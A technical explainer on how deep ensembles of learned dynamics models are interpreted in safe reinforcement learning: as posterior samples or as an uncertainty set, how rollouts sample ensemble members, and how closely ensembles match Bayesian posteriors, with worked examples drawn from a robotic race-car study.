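# Deep ensembles in safe reinforcement learning: posterior samples or uncertainty set

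## What a safety constraint means when the model is learned

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm, such as the energy of its collisions, within a limit. Many methods let the agent learn a model of the system it controls and test its behaviour there first. Since no learned model is exactly right, a common precaution is to train several neural networks, called a deep ensemble, on the same data and treat their differences as a sign of how wrong the model may be. Some researchers treat the networks as samples from a probability distribution over possible worlds, while others treat them as a list of worlds that ought to include the real one. The meaning of "safe" depends on which interpretation is used.

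### The constrained Markov decision process

A small robot makes the vocabulary concrete. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind some tyres without crashing into them. The state x is the list of numbers that describes the car at one instant, seven of them in this case. The action a is the pair of control inputs that the car receives, and the policy π is the rule that picks an action in each state. The dynamics are the function that turns a state and an action into the next state. For the real car this function is f*, the true dynamics, and the car moves according to

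x_{t+1} = f*(x_t, a_t) + w_t,

where w_t is a random disturbance. Every step also brings a reward r(x, a) for progress on the task and a cost c(x, a) for harm. On the race car the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions.

Add up the cost over an episode of T steps, average over the random starting states and disturbances, and the result is the expected cost of the policy under dynamics f:

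J_c(π, f) = E[ c(x_0, a_0) + c(x_1, a_1) + … + c(x_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ].

The expected reward J_r(π, f) has the same form. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the problem

maximise J_r(π, f*) over policies π, subject to J_c(π, f*) ≤ d.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The number d is the budget, which Vignola and colleagues set to 15 for the car. This allows light contact with the tyres but penalises heavy collisions. Part of the appeal of this formulation is convenience. The constraint has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so the same methods can estimate both (*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

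A limit on expected total cost is a fairly weak notion of safety. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) rank safety constraints in three levels. The strictest must hold at every step, the next must hold with a stated probability, and the lowest, which includes limits on expected total cost, only encourages good behaviour. For example, a policy with zero cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 140 in the tenth has an expected cost of 14, so it satisfies a limit of 15. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of limit insufficient in many robotic settings. The discussion of ensembles that follows concerns whether J_c(π, f*) is below d, and a policy that meets this condition can still have occasional runs with very high cost.

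### Why the limit resists a direct check

If f* were known, we could easily check a policy by simulating it many times, averaging the cost and comparing the average with d. Since f* is unknown, one alternative is to run the policy on the real car. But any collisions would then happen before we knew whether the policy was acceptable, and a finite number of runs would give only an estimate of the expected cost.

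The other substitute is to fit a model to recorded data and compute the expected cost in the model. This is inexpensive and harmless, but the estimate can be badly wrong. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that a policy which performs well under transition probabilities estimated from data may not perform well under others, even close ones. Optimisation makes this worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that optimising a policy favours actions with high predicted return, and so finds the places where the model overestimates return. Similarly, among many candidate policies, the optimiser will tend to select those whose cost the model underestimates, because they appear to combine high reward with low cost. A model with a small average error over its training data can therefore have a large error on the policy chosen for deployment.

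So far the constraint concerns one final policy. A robot that learns on the job executes a whole series of policies π_0, π_1, π_2, …, one per episode, and Vignola and colleagues require that

J_c(π_n, f*) ≤ d for every episode n.

They point out that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only at convergence and may exceed the cost budget before then. Staying safe throughout training is harder for three compounding reasons. The agent runs its first policies when it has the least data. To improve, it has to visit states it knows little about, where its cost predictions are least reliable. The risk also accumulates over episodes. The race car ran for 75 episodes, and if each policy independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the budget, the chance that at least one did would be about 53%.

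Without some prior knowledge of the dynamics, no policy can be certified as safe at the start, so theoretical work in this area assumes that at least one policy is safe under every initially plausible model. For the car, Vignola and colleagues approximated this assumption by first collecting 25,000 real transitions with a safe but mediocre policy.

### Noise and ignorance

A prediction about the car can be uncertain for two reasons. If the car enters the same bend a hundred times at the same speed, with the same steering, and comes out in slightly different positions, that spread is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains when the dynamics are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge. For example, if no recorded run took the bend at full speed, the model can't reliably predict whether the car will grip or slide, even though the physics determines which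 will happen.

The expected cost J_c(π, f) already averages over the first kind of uncertainty, because the expectation is taken over the disturbances w_t. The second kind is uncertainty about which f to use in the formula. Confusing the two can be enough to invalidate a safety claim. For example, "the cost stays below 15 with probability 95%" may refer to 95% of runs under fixed dynamics or to 95% of the probability assigned to possible dynamics, and neither implies the other.

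The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the example suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either kind depending on the model class and its inputs. For example, the race car's controls and motion capture both have delays, so Vignola and colleagues fed the networks a window of past measurements. A network given only the present state would have had to treat much of the delays' effect as noise. Textbook definitions often add that epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes this as a definition. The objection matters in practice here because more laps on a dry floor will not reduce the uncertainty about how the car behaves on a wet one.

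### The deep ensemble

A deep ensemble consists of M separately trained networks, called members. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the method in 2017, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as non-Bayesian in origin. Each network starts from different random weights, and some versions also train each one on a resampled copy of the data. Ensembles commonly have five members, with diminishing returns beyond that. In a dynamics ensemble, member m takes a state and an action and returns a mean prediction of the next state, f_m(x, a), and usually a variance. Frauenknecht and colleagues give the standard interpretation, in which the variance inside each member captures aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between members, measured by the spread of their mean predictions, reflects epistemic uncertainty. The members should agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data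 are scarce, such as at full speed in the bend.

The "should" in that description is a substantial assumption. Disagreement measures how far apart the members are, but safety depends on how far they are from f*, which no one can observe directly.

### Posterior, uncertainty set and coverage

A posterior is a probability distribution over models. One begins with a prior p(f), which says how plausible each f was before any data, and updates it on the data D by Bayes' rule:

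p(f | D) ∝ p(D | f) p(f).

Bayesian updating shifts probability toward models that explain the data well. For a neural network, the posterior is a distribution over its weights. It is intractable in all but the simplest cases, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, so every practical method approximates it.

An uncertainty set F is an unweighted set of candidate dynamics, and the policy must handle every one of them. In Grand-Clément's account, the set contains all dynamics that are plausible given the data. One simple way to construct it is to include all transition probabilities within a distance ε of the estimated ones, with a larger ε where there are few observations.

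Coverage is how often the true value falls inside the stated interval or set. If a model gives 90% intervals for the car's next position and only 70 of 100 actual positions fall inside, its coverage is 70%. This is called undercoverage, and it means the stated uncertainty is too small. A model is calibrated if its intervals contain the true value at the stated rate.

Gillis and Trappenberg distinguish marginal coverage, which holds on average over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which holds for each input or subgroup. Marginal coverage can be high even when the intervals fail in one fast bend, and a policy may drive through that bend on every lap. The theory of Vignola and colleagues needs a much stronger guarantee than marginal coverage. They model the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose posterior has an exact formula. Under their assumptions,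 with probability at least 1 − δ, f* lies inside the stated bounds at all states and actions and in all episodes at once. Their neural-network version has no such theorem, and they present it as an empirical heuristic.

### The two readings

Let δ be the risk that the designer will tolerate. On the posterior reading, a policy is safe if

P[ J_c(π, f) ≤ d | D ] ≥ 1 − δ, where f follows the posterior p(f | D).

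On the set reading, it is safe if

J_c(π, f) ≤ d for every f in F.

The first condition is a form of the percentile criterion presented in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The second is used in robust Markov decision processes, where an imagined adversary picks the worst dynamics in the set.

Optimising the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known or expected. Grand-Clément shows that for a general convex set, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Ensembles offer a practical approximation, since simulating a policy in five networks is easy. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives each member of a finite ensemble equal weight and uses the result as an approximate posterior. Vignola and colleagues use five networks on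 the race car and impose the cost limit on all of them. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (Yarden As and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches by sampling models from an approximate posterior and taking the largest cost estimate among the samples.

The same five networks can be treated as posterior samples or as an uncertainty set, and the choice can change whether a policy satisfies the constraint. Suppose they predict expected costs of 9, 11, 12, 13 and 22 for some policy, against a budget of 15. Treated as posterior samples, they give a probability of about 80% that the policy stays within budget, so it passes if δ is 0.2 and fails if δ is 0.05. If they are an uncertainty set, the policy fails whatever the value of δ, because the highest prediction exceeds the budget. Replacing the member that predicts 9 with a second copy of the one that predicts 22 lowers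 the posterior estimate to 60%, because that estimate depends on how many members are within budget, but it leaves the worst case unchanged.

The gap between the two readings persists even when the uncertainty set is built from the posterior. In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) work through a small problem with a single uncertain transition into three end states, two with reward 0.25 and one with reward −1. The posterior gives the bad state a mean probability of about 0.04. They calculate that the posterior supports a return of at least 0.17 at 80% confidence. They then build a set around the mean that should contain the true probabilities with 80% confidence, and the worst model in that set yields a return of only 0.025. A designer who required a return of at least 0.1 would therefore accept the system under the posterior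 reading and reject it under the set reading. The rejection depends on a model that gives the bad state a probability of 0.18, although the posterior puts only about a 2% chance on a value that high.

The posterior reading is not necessarily better. Its probability describes models drawn from p(f | D), so it applies to the real car only to the extent that this distribution reasonably represents what is known about f*. Vignola and colleagues raise this objection to scenario optimization, an older method that samples models from a distribution and enforces the constraints on the samples. Its guarantee concerns that distribution and does not by itself certify a fixed f* that was never drawn from it. The set reading needs no weights. If the cost stays within budget under every f in F, and f* is in F, then the cost stays within budget under f*. So if F contains f* with probability at least 1 −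 δ, the verdict is right with at least that probability. The guarantee therefore depends on coverage, and using five networks does not by itself ensure that F contains f*.

What counts as "more uncertain" can also depend on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a case in which the data have left only two possible models, each predicting a different outcome with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many models remain plausible.

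### Ensembles of dynamics and ensembles of critics

Some ensembles in safe reinforcement learning consist of cost critics instead of dynamics models. Many algorithms also train a cost critic, a network Q_c(x, a) that predicts the total future cost of taking action a in state x and following the policy from then on. A critic predicts this total directly, whereas a dynamics model predicts one step and has to be rolled forward to obtain a cost.

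The spread in an ensemble of critics therefore reflects uncertainty about future cost rather than about the dynamics. Five critics trained on simulated data from one dynamics model may estimate future costs differently, but they all inherit that model's mistakes about how the car moves, so their agreement is little evidence about f*. A critic may also be a poor fit, so its output need not match the expected cost under any possible dynamics. The two readings above concern f, and they apply to critics only if each critic is tied to a particular member of the dynamics ensemble.

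Vignola and colleagues tie each cost estimate to one dynamics member by giving their cost critic the member's index m as an extra input. Averaged over starting states, Q_c(x, π(x), m) approximates J_c(π, f_m), and the constraint applies to each m separately. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm from the same offline data but constrained only the mean critic. Over three random seeds on the real car, the version that constrained every member stayed within the budget throughout, while the mean-critic version incurred higher costs during training. Three seeds on one car is thin evidence. Both versions also began with the same dynamics model and critics, so the comparison tests how to use an ensemble and doesn't show whether its members were close to f*.

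## Training the members and rolling them forward

Most dynamics ensembles follow a recipe from two papers. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016 preprint, usually dated by its 2017 conference version) proposed it for ordinary prediction tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) applied it to learned dynamics in an algorithm called PETS, short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". A cost estimate needs a whole trajectory rather than a single prediction, so PETS also needed a rule for which network computes each step, and that rule determines whether a member represents a possible world.

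### What one member learns

Training adjusts a member's weights so that its mean f_m(x, a) and variance σ_m²(x, a) minimise the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For one coordinate of one recorded transition this is, up to a constant,

½ log σ_m² + (x′ − f_m)² / (2σ_m²),

where x′ is the next state that actually occurred. A large predicted variance softens the penalty for a miss but costs something through the logarithm. Suppose the mean misses by 0.2. A predicted standard deviation of 0.1 gives a loss of −0.30, one of 1.0 gives 0.02, and one of 0.2 gives −1.11, the minimum. The network therefore does best when its predicted spread matches the size of its errors.

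One could instead train each network on squared error alone and use only the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve and got worse uncertainty estimates than with a learned variance. The learned variance may matter less for control. In *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Nagabandi and colleagues (2019) trained a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom to rotate two balls in its palm, and found a learned variance unnecessary for good results. But they measured task success, and a model can be good enough for that even if its error estimates are poor.

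Training constrains the predicted variance only where there are data. Chua and colleagues noticed that outside the training data the variance sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded, so they kept it between the lowest and highest values it took on that data. This stabilises planning, but the variance is still arbitrary within those bounds in a bend that no one has driven at full speed.

The learned variance also includes systematic error. If a member's mean is off by b in some region and the true noise there has variance σ², the loss is lowest at σ_m² = σ² + b². *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) gives an example with a single input, where the data in one region were almost free of noise but the curve was hard to fit. The ensemble fit the curve poorly there, and its estimated noise was high even though its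 members disagreed little.

The difference between consistent error and random noise matters more over a trajectory than over one step, because a simulation draws fresh noise at each step. An error of 0.1 in the same direction for ten steps adds up to 1.0, whereas independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step adds up to a standard deviation of 0.32.

### What makes the members differ

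Write f̄ for the average of the M mean predictions. If we treat the ensemble as one equally weighted mixture, its variance at a given state and action is

(1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (f_m − f̄)².

The second term is the disagreement. It can only reflect whatever made the networks come out differently, and the recipe offers three sources.

Ensemble members differ mainly because they start from different initial weights. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, and the starting point influences which solution training reaches. The order of the training data has a similar effect. Varying these two factors shows how much the result depends on the training procedure, but not how it would have changed if the car had recorded different laps.

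Designers use bootstrap resampling to try to represent that. For each member, they draw N transitions with replacement from the N recorded, so some appear several times and others not at all. On average, a member sees about 63% of the distinct transitions, or roughly 15,800 of the 25,000 that Vignola and colleagues collected for the race car. PETS uses bootstrapping. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made results worse, presumably because each network learns from less data. They recommend training every member on the full dataset, with random initial weights and shuffled data. Nagabandi and colleagues also left bootstrapping out.

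Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated how much uncertainty an ensemble misses when all its members train on the same data. On four classification tasks, they trained one ensemble on the full data and others on reweighted copies of it, then split the total epistemic uncertainty into a part due to random seeds and a part due to the data. The data part was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed part. By this measure, a plain deep ensemble misses very roughly a sixth to a third of the total because it leaves out the data part, and somewhat more because it recovered most but not all of the seed part. The ratio was largest for the smallest dataset, 900 images of skin lesions. This is only one task, but it suggests that the data part may also be large for a robot in its first episodes, when it has little data.

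Jain and Bates think the result explains why deep ensembles work, since the ensembles capture the larger part of the uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from a similar split in regression. They trained 10 networks on each of 20 freshly generated synthetic datasets to measure the full variation. A 10-member deep ensemble captured only the part due to the training procedure. Bootstrapped ensembles also fell short of the full variation, since resampling can reweight the recorded laps but can't add new ones. The second view seems more relevant to a safety claim, because an ensemble that captures most of the uncertainty may be excellent for deciding where to collect data but still too narrow to bound a cost.

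None of the three sources represents an error that every network makes under every seed and resampling. The recipe also includes no prior over dynamics, although modified ensembles add one to bring the members closer to posterior samples.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five members as a default, Chua and colleagues found five sufficient in all their experiments, and Vignola and colleagues use five throughout the neural-network version of their algorithm. When Vignola and colleagues varied the number on a simulated cart that balances a pole, five members were enough to stay within the budget, and larger ensembles left a wider margin but performed slightly worse. More members give a finer sample of what the training procedure can produce, but they don't change the procedure. *HopCast* (2025), which adds networks until the uncertainty is calibrated, reports cases where the uncertainty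 stopped growing while the model was still overconfident. Sharing early layers among members saves computation but tends to reduce their diversity.

### Which member takes the next step

A rollout is a simulated trajectory. The simulator applies the policy to the current state, draws the next state from a member's predicted Gaussian, and repeats this for T steps. PETS runs 20 rollouts at a time through five members, and Chua and colleagues compare several ways of assigning members to steps. In TS∞, each rollout keeps the same member throughout, while in TS1 it draws a new member at random at every step. A simpler method averages the members' predictions and feeds that average back to all of them as the next state.

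In a small example, a robot starts at position 0 and a hazard lies at +0.8. The ensemble has two members, and neither predicts any noise. Under a given policy, one member predicts that the robot moves by +0.1 at each of the episode's 10 steps, and the other predicts −0.1.

If each rollout keeps its member, the robot ends at +1.0 or −1.0, and the probability of ending at or beyond the hazard is 1/2. If the member is drawn at random at each step, the robot ends that far out only when at least nine of the ten draws are +0.1. Ten sequences have exactly nine and one has all ten, so the probability is 11/1024, or about 1.1%. With the averaged prediction the robot never moves, and the probability is 0. The members still disagree at every step, but the simulation discards the disagreement before it can accumulate. If an adversary picks the member at each step to cause the most harm, it picks +0.1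 every time and the robot reaches +1.0.

Now suppose the cost is 1 if the robot ends at or beyond the hazard and 0 otherwise, with a budget of 0.1. Keeping the members separate gives expected costs of 1 and 0. The policy then has only a 50% chance of being within budget if we treat the members as posterior samples, and it fails if we treat them as an uncertainty set. Redrawing gives a single expected cost of 0.011, which is well within budget.

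The reason is that redrawing simulates a different object. At every step the next state comes from the averaged distribution

p̄(x′ | x, a) = (1/M) Σ p_m(x′ | x, a),

where p_m is member m's predicted distribution. This describes one world with extra noise, so it yields one expected cost, and uncertainty about which world is real has become randomness within a world. Both readings need a separate J_c(π, f_m) for each member, and only a rollout that keeps its member estimates that. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, a 2026 paper, makes the same point in terms of dependence: a fixed member links all the transitions in a rollout, so independent draws can't generally replace it. Keeping the member also lets the designer separate the two kinds of uncertainty at the end of a rollout. The spread among rollouts of the same member is aleatoric, and the spread between the members'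 averages is epistemic.

Of the four rules, only keeping the same member throughout a rollout treats that member as a fixed hypothesis about the world. The adversary can choose a different member at each step. This makes no difference in the example, where the worst sequence repeats one member, but it can matter a lot in other cases. Suppose member A predicts that the robot moves by +0.1 per step while it is below +0.5 and then stops, and member B predicts that it stays still below +0.5 and moves by +0.1 per step from there on. Under either member alone, the robot never gets from 0 to the hazard, but an adversary that uses A for five steps and then B for five brings it to +1.0.

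| Rule for choosing the member | Members +0.1 and −0.1 | Members A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one for the whole rollout | 1/2 | 0 |
| Redraw at every step (TS1) | 11/1024, about 1.1% | 56/1024, about 5.5% |
| Feed back the mean | 0 | 0 |
| Adversary chooses at every step | reaches +1.0 | reaches +1.0 |

Redrawing members during a rollout is therefore not always the more optimistic choice. With A and B, it can produce a rollout that reaches the hazard even though neither member alone predicts this. Whether the danger is real depends on f*. If A is right about the lower half of the track and B about the upper half, the real robot reaches the hazard, and rollouts that keep one member throughout miss it. Keeping one member accurately shows what that member implies, but this is useful only if some member is roughly right everywhere the policy goes.

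### How much the choice matters in practice

Frauenknecht and colleagues describe redrawing as the typical way to use a probabilistic ensemble, but they criticise it for producing too much spread, which looks like the opposite fault. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they trained five members on 1,000 real rollouts of a one-dimensional random walk, and the TS1 rollouts spread much more widely than the real ones.

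The two complaints are compatible. In the example with steps of +0.1 and −0.1, the real robot follows one rule, so its final position has no random spread. Redrawing gives that position a standard deviation of 0.32, and keeping the members gives 1.0. Redrawing therefore overstates how random the world is and understates how far a persistent error could carry the robot. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps under redrawing, but in proportion to the number of steps when the members are kept, so after 100 steps it is 1 with redrawing and 10 with kept members.

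The original experiments show little sign of this. Chua and colleagues compared the propagation methods on four simulated control tasks and found that the choice of model mattered more. Ensembles of networks with a learned variance did best in all but the simplest task, while more advanced ways of propagating uncertainty brought only minor improvements. But these experiments measured reward, and PETS executes only the first action of each plan before replanning from the state it reached, which stops many errors from accumulating. Replanning therefore hides the accumulation of errors, which matters for a limit on the total cost of an episode. The differences are easier to see in tests of calibration over several steps, where *HopCast* reports better results on average for trajectory sampling than for feeding back the mean.

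Vignola and colleagues compared drawing whole functions with TS1 under a cost limit, using Gaussian processes instead of networks. A function drawn from a Gaussian process gives the same prediction whenever the trajectory returns to the same state and action, so drawing one is the counterpart of keeping a member. In one version, they drew functions from the prior, kept them throughout learning, and clipped them to the current confidence bounds as data came in. In the other, they drew new functions from the posterior in every episode before clipping. TS1 for a Gaussian process means drawing each transition independently from the posterior at the current state and action. Their safety theorem doesn't cover TS1, because the independent draws don't define a single function.

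All three versions used 30 samples, the same planner and five random seeds on two tasks: swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. Their rewards were close, averaging −190.3 for prior functions, −195.6 for posterior functions and −185.5 for TS1 on the pendulum, and falling within 0.3 of one another on the cart. Neither TS1 nor the prior functions produced any observed violation. The posterior functions produced small violations on the cart, with a mean of 0.025 for the worst trajectory against a budget of 1.5. A violation in just one of the five seeds would produce the reported mean and standard deviation, so this result does not establish that whole-function samples are less safe. Vignola and colleagues used TS1 for their main Gaussian process experiments because it needed less computation and matched the sampling in an earlier algorithm.

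Enforcing the limit on the posterior mean alone led to violations in both tasks, so they were not so easy that any method would have passed. Still, the result is weak support for redrawing in general, because the algorithm penalises a cost overrun in each of the 30 rollouts separately. This gives rare trajectories more influence than they would have in an algorithm that averages the cost over its redrawn rollouts. In the hazard example, one redrawn rollout reaches the hazard about 1.1% of the time, but at least one out of 30 does so about 28% of the time.

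For the race car, Vignola and colleagues used a neural-network version of their method that keeps every member's predictions during rollouts instead of using TS1. It builds on MBPO, a 2019 algorithm that redraws the member at every step.

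## Treating the members as samples from a posterior

If the ensemble members are samples from a posterior, the share of them whose expected cost is within the budget estimates P[J_c(π, f) ≤ d | D]. But no step of training samples from a posterior, so using this estimate requires an argument that separately trained networks behave like posterior samples. It also requires enough networks to estimate a small probability of exceeding the budget.

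### The argument from modes

Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the network's weights θ to the training loss. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) points out that the Gaussian loss plus this penalty is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a posterior whose prior on the weights is Gaussian with variance 1/λ. The weights of a member trained this way are therefore at a mode, a local peak of that posterior. The ensemble replaces the posterior with M point masses of probability 1/M, one at each member's weights. Putting these into the Bayesian formulas gives the ensemble's usual mean and variance.

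Hoffmann and Elster call this approximation crude. The case for it anyway comes from Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. A Bayesian prediction is an average over all weights,

p(x′ | x, a, D) = ∫ p(x′ | x, a, θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

and a designer can afford only a few terms of it. A second network that predicts almost the same as the first adds little. Networks from one basin, a region of weights that training leads to the same solution, tend to predict alike, while networks from different basins differ more. A handful of networks from separate basins may therefore approximate the average better than many samples from a single basin.

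Wilson and Izmailov tested how closely a deep ensemble matches the posterior on a one-dimensional curve-fitting problem, using 200 long runs of a slow but accurate sampler as the reference. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to the reference even in the gaps between clusters of data. A standard variational method, which fits one simple distribution to the posterior, was far too confident there. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer, but drawing more samples from the variational fit barely helped.

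They also address the concern that an ensemble is a blend of models. Bayesian averaging assumes that one hypothesis is right and spreads probability over several only because the data can't yet identify which one. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on a single hypothesis, and they expect the ensemble members to converge in the same way. This suits a safety constraint because the car has only one f*.

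Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go further and prove that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging, but under a prior chosen after seeing the data. Empirical Bayes uses the prior that makes the observed data as probable as possible. If any prior is allowed, the priors that do this best put all their mass on the weights that fit the data best. Those weights all fit equally well, so applying Bayes' rule gives a posterior equal to the prior.

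This exactness does little to support a safety claim, because the theorem holds for any distribution over the best-fitting weights. Suppose two networks fit equally well, one predicting a cost of 11 and the other 22, against a budget of 15. The theorem holds whether their probabilities are 50% and 50% or 99% and 1%, so the prior determines the probability of staying within budget.

### What the optimiser leaves out

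Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, show where the missing probabilities would have to come from. The posterior is the unique distribution Q over weights that minimises

(average loss under Q) + KL(Q, prior),

where the loss is the negative log-likelihood and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from the prior. Without the second term, every mixture of equally good minima scores the same. Ordinary ensemble training has no such term for the distribution of members. Weight decay acts on each network separately and does not decide how many should end up in each basin.

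The number of ensemble members that end up in a basin depends on how many random starting points lead there. Suppose the posterior probability that a policy is unsafe is 20%, but training reaches the basin of models in which it is unsafe from only 2% of starting points. All five members of an ensemble will miss that basin about 90% of the time. Training a thousand members would give a more precise estimate of the 2%, not of the 20%.

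*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) makes the same objection in terms of the training algorithm. Gradient ascent on the log posterior climbs to a peak and stops. Turning it into a sampler requires either adding random noise of the right size at each step (Langevin sampling) or making the members interact. Plain ensembles do neither, and *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that they don't converge to the posterior even with infinitely many members.

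The point masses also have no width. Weights close to a mode may fit the data nearly as well as the mode itself but make different predictions. Hoffmann and Elster warn that ignoring these nearby weights can greatly understate epistemic uncertainty, and that the error may be hard to see in the total predicted variance when most of that variance is noise. They replace each point mass with a narrow Gaussian, which they compute after training and only for the last layer. This replacement can only increase the estimated epistemic variance.

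### When randomised training gives exact samples

A modified recipe produces exact posterior samples when the model is linear in its weights, with Gaussian noise of known variance and a Gaussian prior. For each member, the recipe draws a set of weights from the prior and adds fresh simulated noise to every recorded target. It then fits the member to the noisy targets while penalising the distance of its weights from the drawn weights instead of from zero.

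Take a robot with one unknown number, its drift θ, and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Four measurements with noise variance 1 average 0.5. Bayes' rule gives a posterior with mean 0.4 and variance 0.2. Ordinary regularised training has a single optimum, so every member lands on 0.4 whatever its seed. A randomised member lands on

θ_m = [4(0.5 + e_m) + u_m] / 5,

where u_m is the draw from the prior and e_m is the average of the four added noises, with variance 1/4. Its mean is 0.4 and its variance is (16 × 1/4 + 1)/25 = 0.2, exactly as in the posterior.

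Both sources of randomness are necessary. Suppose the policy exceeds its budget whenever the drift is above 1:

| What varies between members | Variance of θ_m | Probability of exceeding the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | 0 | 0 |
| The draw from the prior | 0.04 | 0.13% |
| The noise on the targets | 0.16 | 6.7% |
| Both | 0.20 | 9.0% |

Anchored ensembles apply the first half of this recipe to neural networks by pulling each member towards its own draw from the prior. In the drift example, anchoring alone leaves out four fifths of the variance. Drawing the anchors with variance 5 instead of 1 would restore it, but the right variance depends on the data and is hard to calculate for a large network.

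Ensembles with randomised priors instead give each member a second network with fixed random weights, and add its output to that of the trained network. Where there are data, the trained network learns to correct the random network's errors. Elsewhere it has no data to learn the correction from, so the members tend to keep disagreeing, which is useful in a bend that no one has driven at full speed. But the size of that disagreement depends largely on the scale the designer chose for the random networks, and the proof that the members are exact posterior samples applies only to models that are linear in their weights.

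### Pushing the members apart

Repulsive ensembles, which D'Angelo and Fortuin propose, train all members together. Each member θ_i moves at every step in the direction

∇ log p(θ_i | D) − ∇ log ρ(θ_i),

where ρ is an estimate of how densely the members crowd together. The first term pulls a member towards a mode, and the second pushes it away from the others. The two balance when ρ matches the posterior. The estimate of ρ becomes exact only as the number of members goes to infinity, so five mutually repelling networks carry no guarantee.

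Repulsion also has to act on the functions the networks compute, because two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. When D'Angelo and Fortuin fitted a one-dimensional curve to two clusters of data, both plain ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights missed the uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. Ensembles with repulsion between functions closely resembled the reference posterior.

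This conflicts with Wilson and Izmailov's experiment, where 50 plain networks did well in such gaps. The two toy problems differ in their data and networks, so a good match on one is weak evidence of a good match on another problem. The race car's data could easily have such a gap, with many slow laps, a few fast ones and none in between.

On real images the benefit was mixed. D'Angelo and Fortuin trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether uncertain predictions could flag images from another dataset. Function-space repulsion increased the members' relative disagreement on the unfamiliar images. But it lowered the score for flagging images by the entropy of the averaged prediction from 0.84 to about 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* concludes from this and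 similar work that ensembles with convergence guarantees don't beat plain ones in practice.

### Comparisons with a reference posterior

The most direct test is to compute the posterior by brute force and compare the ensemble with it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues did this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC simulates a particle sliding over the posterior surface and yields exact samples if it runs for long enough. On CIFAR-10, the run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes over the data.

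The averaged predictions of a 50-member ensemble gave the same class as HMC for 91.5% of test images. One HMC run agreed with the other two on 94.0%, which is a practical ceiling for the ensemble's agreement. The average total variation distance, which is 0 for identical class probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap, was 0.115 between the ensemble and HMC and 0.074 between HMC runs. A standard variational method did worse than the ensemble, at 0.136. So the ensemble was closer to the posterior than a more obviously Bayesian method, but its predictions still differed measurably from HMC's and were more confident.

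On artificially corrupted images, the ensemble's distance from HMC grew to 0.220. But the ensemble classified 77% of these images correctly and HMC only 71%, even though HMC approximates the posterior more closely. The car could face a similar problem on a wet floor, where even perfect posterior samples may misrepresent its dynamics if the prior and noise model don't suit the new conditions.

The HMC samples may not cover the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found no sign in the predictions that HMC had failed to converge, but the separate runs did not fully mix in weight space, and no test can rule out an undiscovered region. Their networks classified images, whereas a dynamics model predicts continuous states over many steps, so the comparison with HMC doesn't show how well an ensemble of five dynamics networks approximates its posterior.

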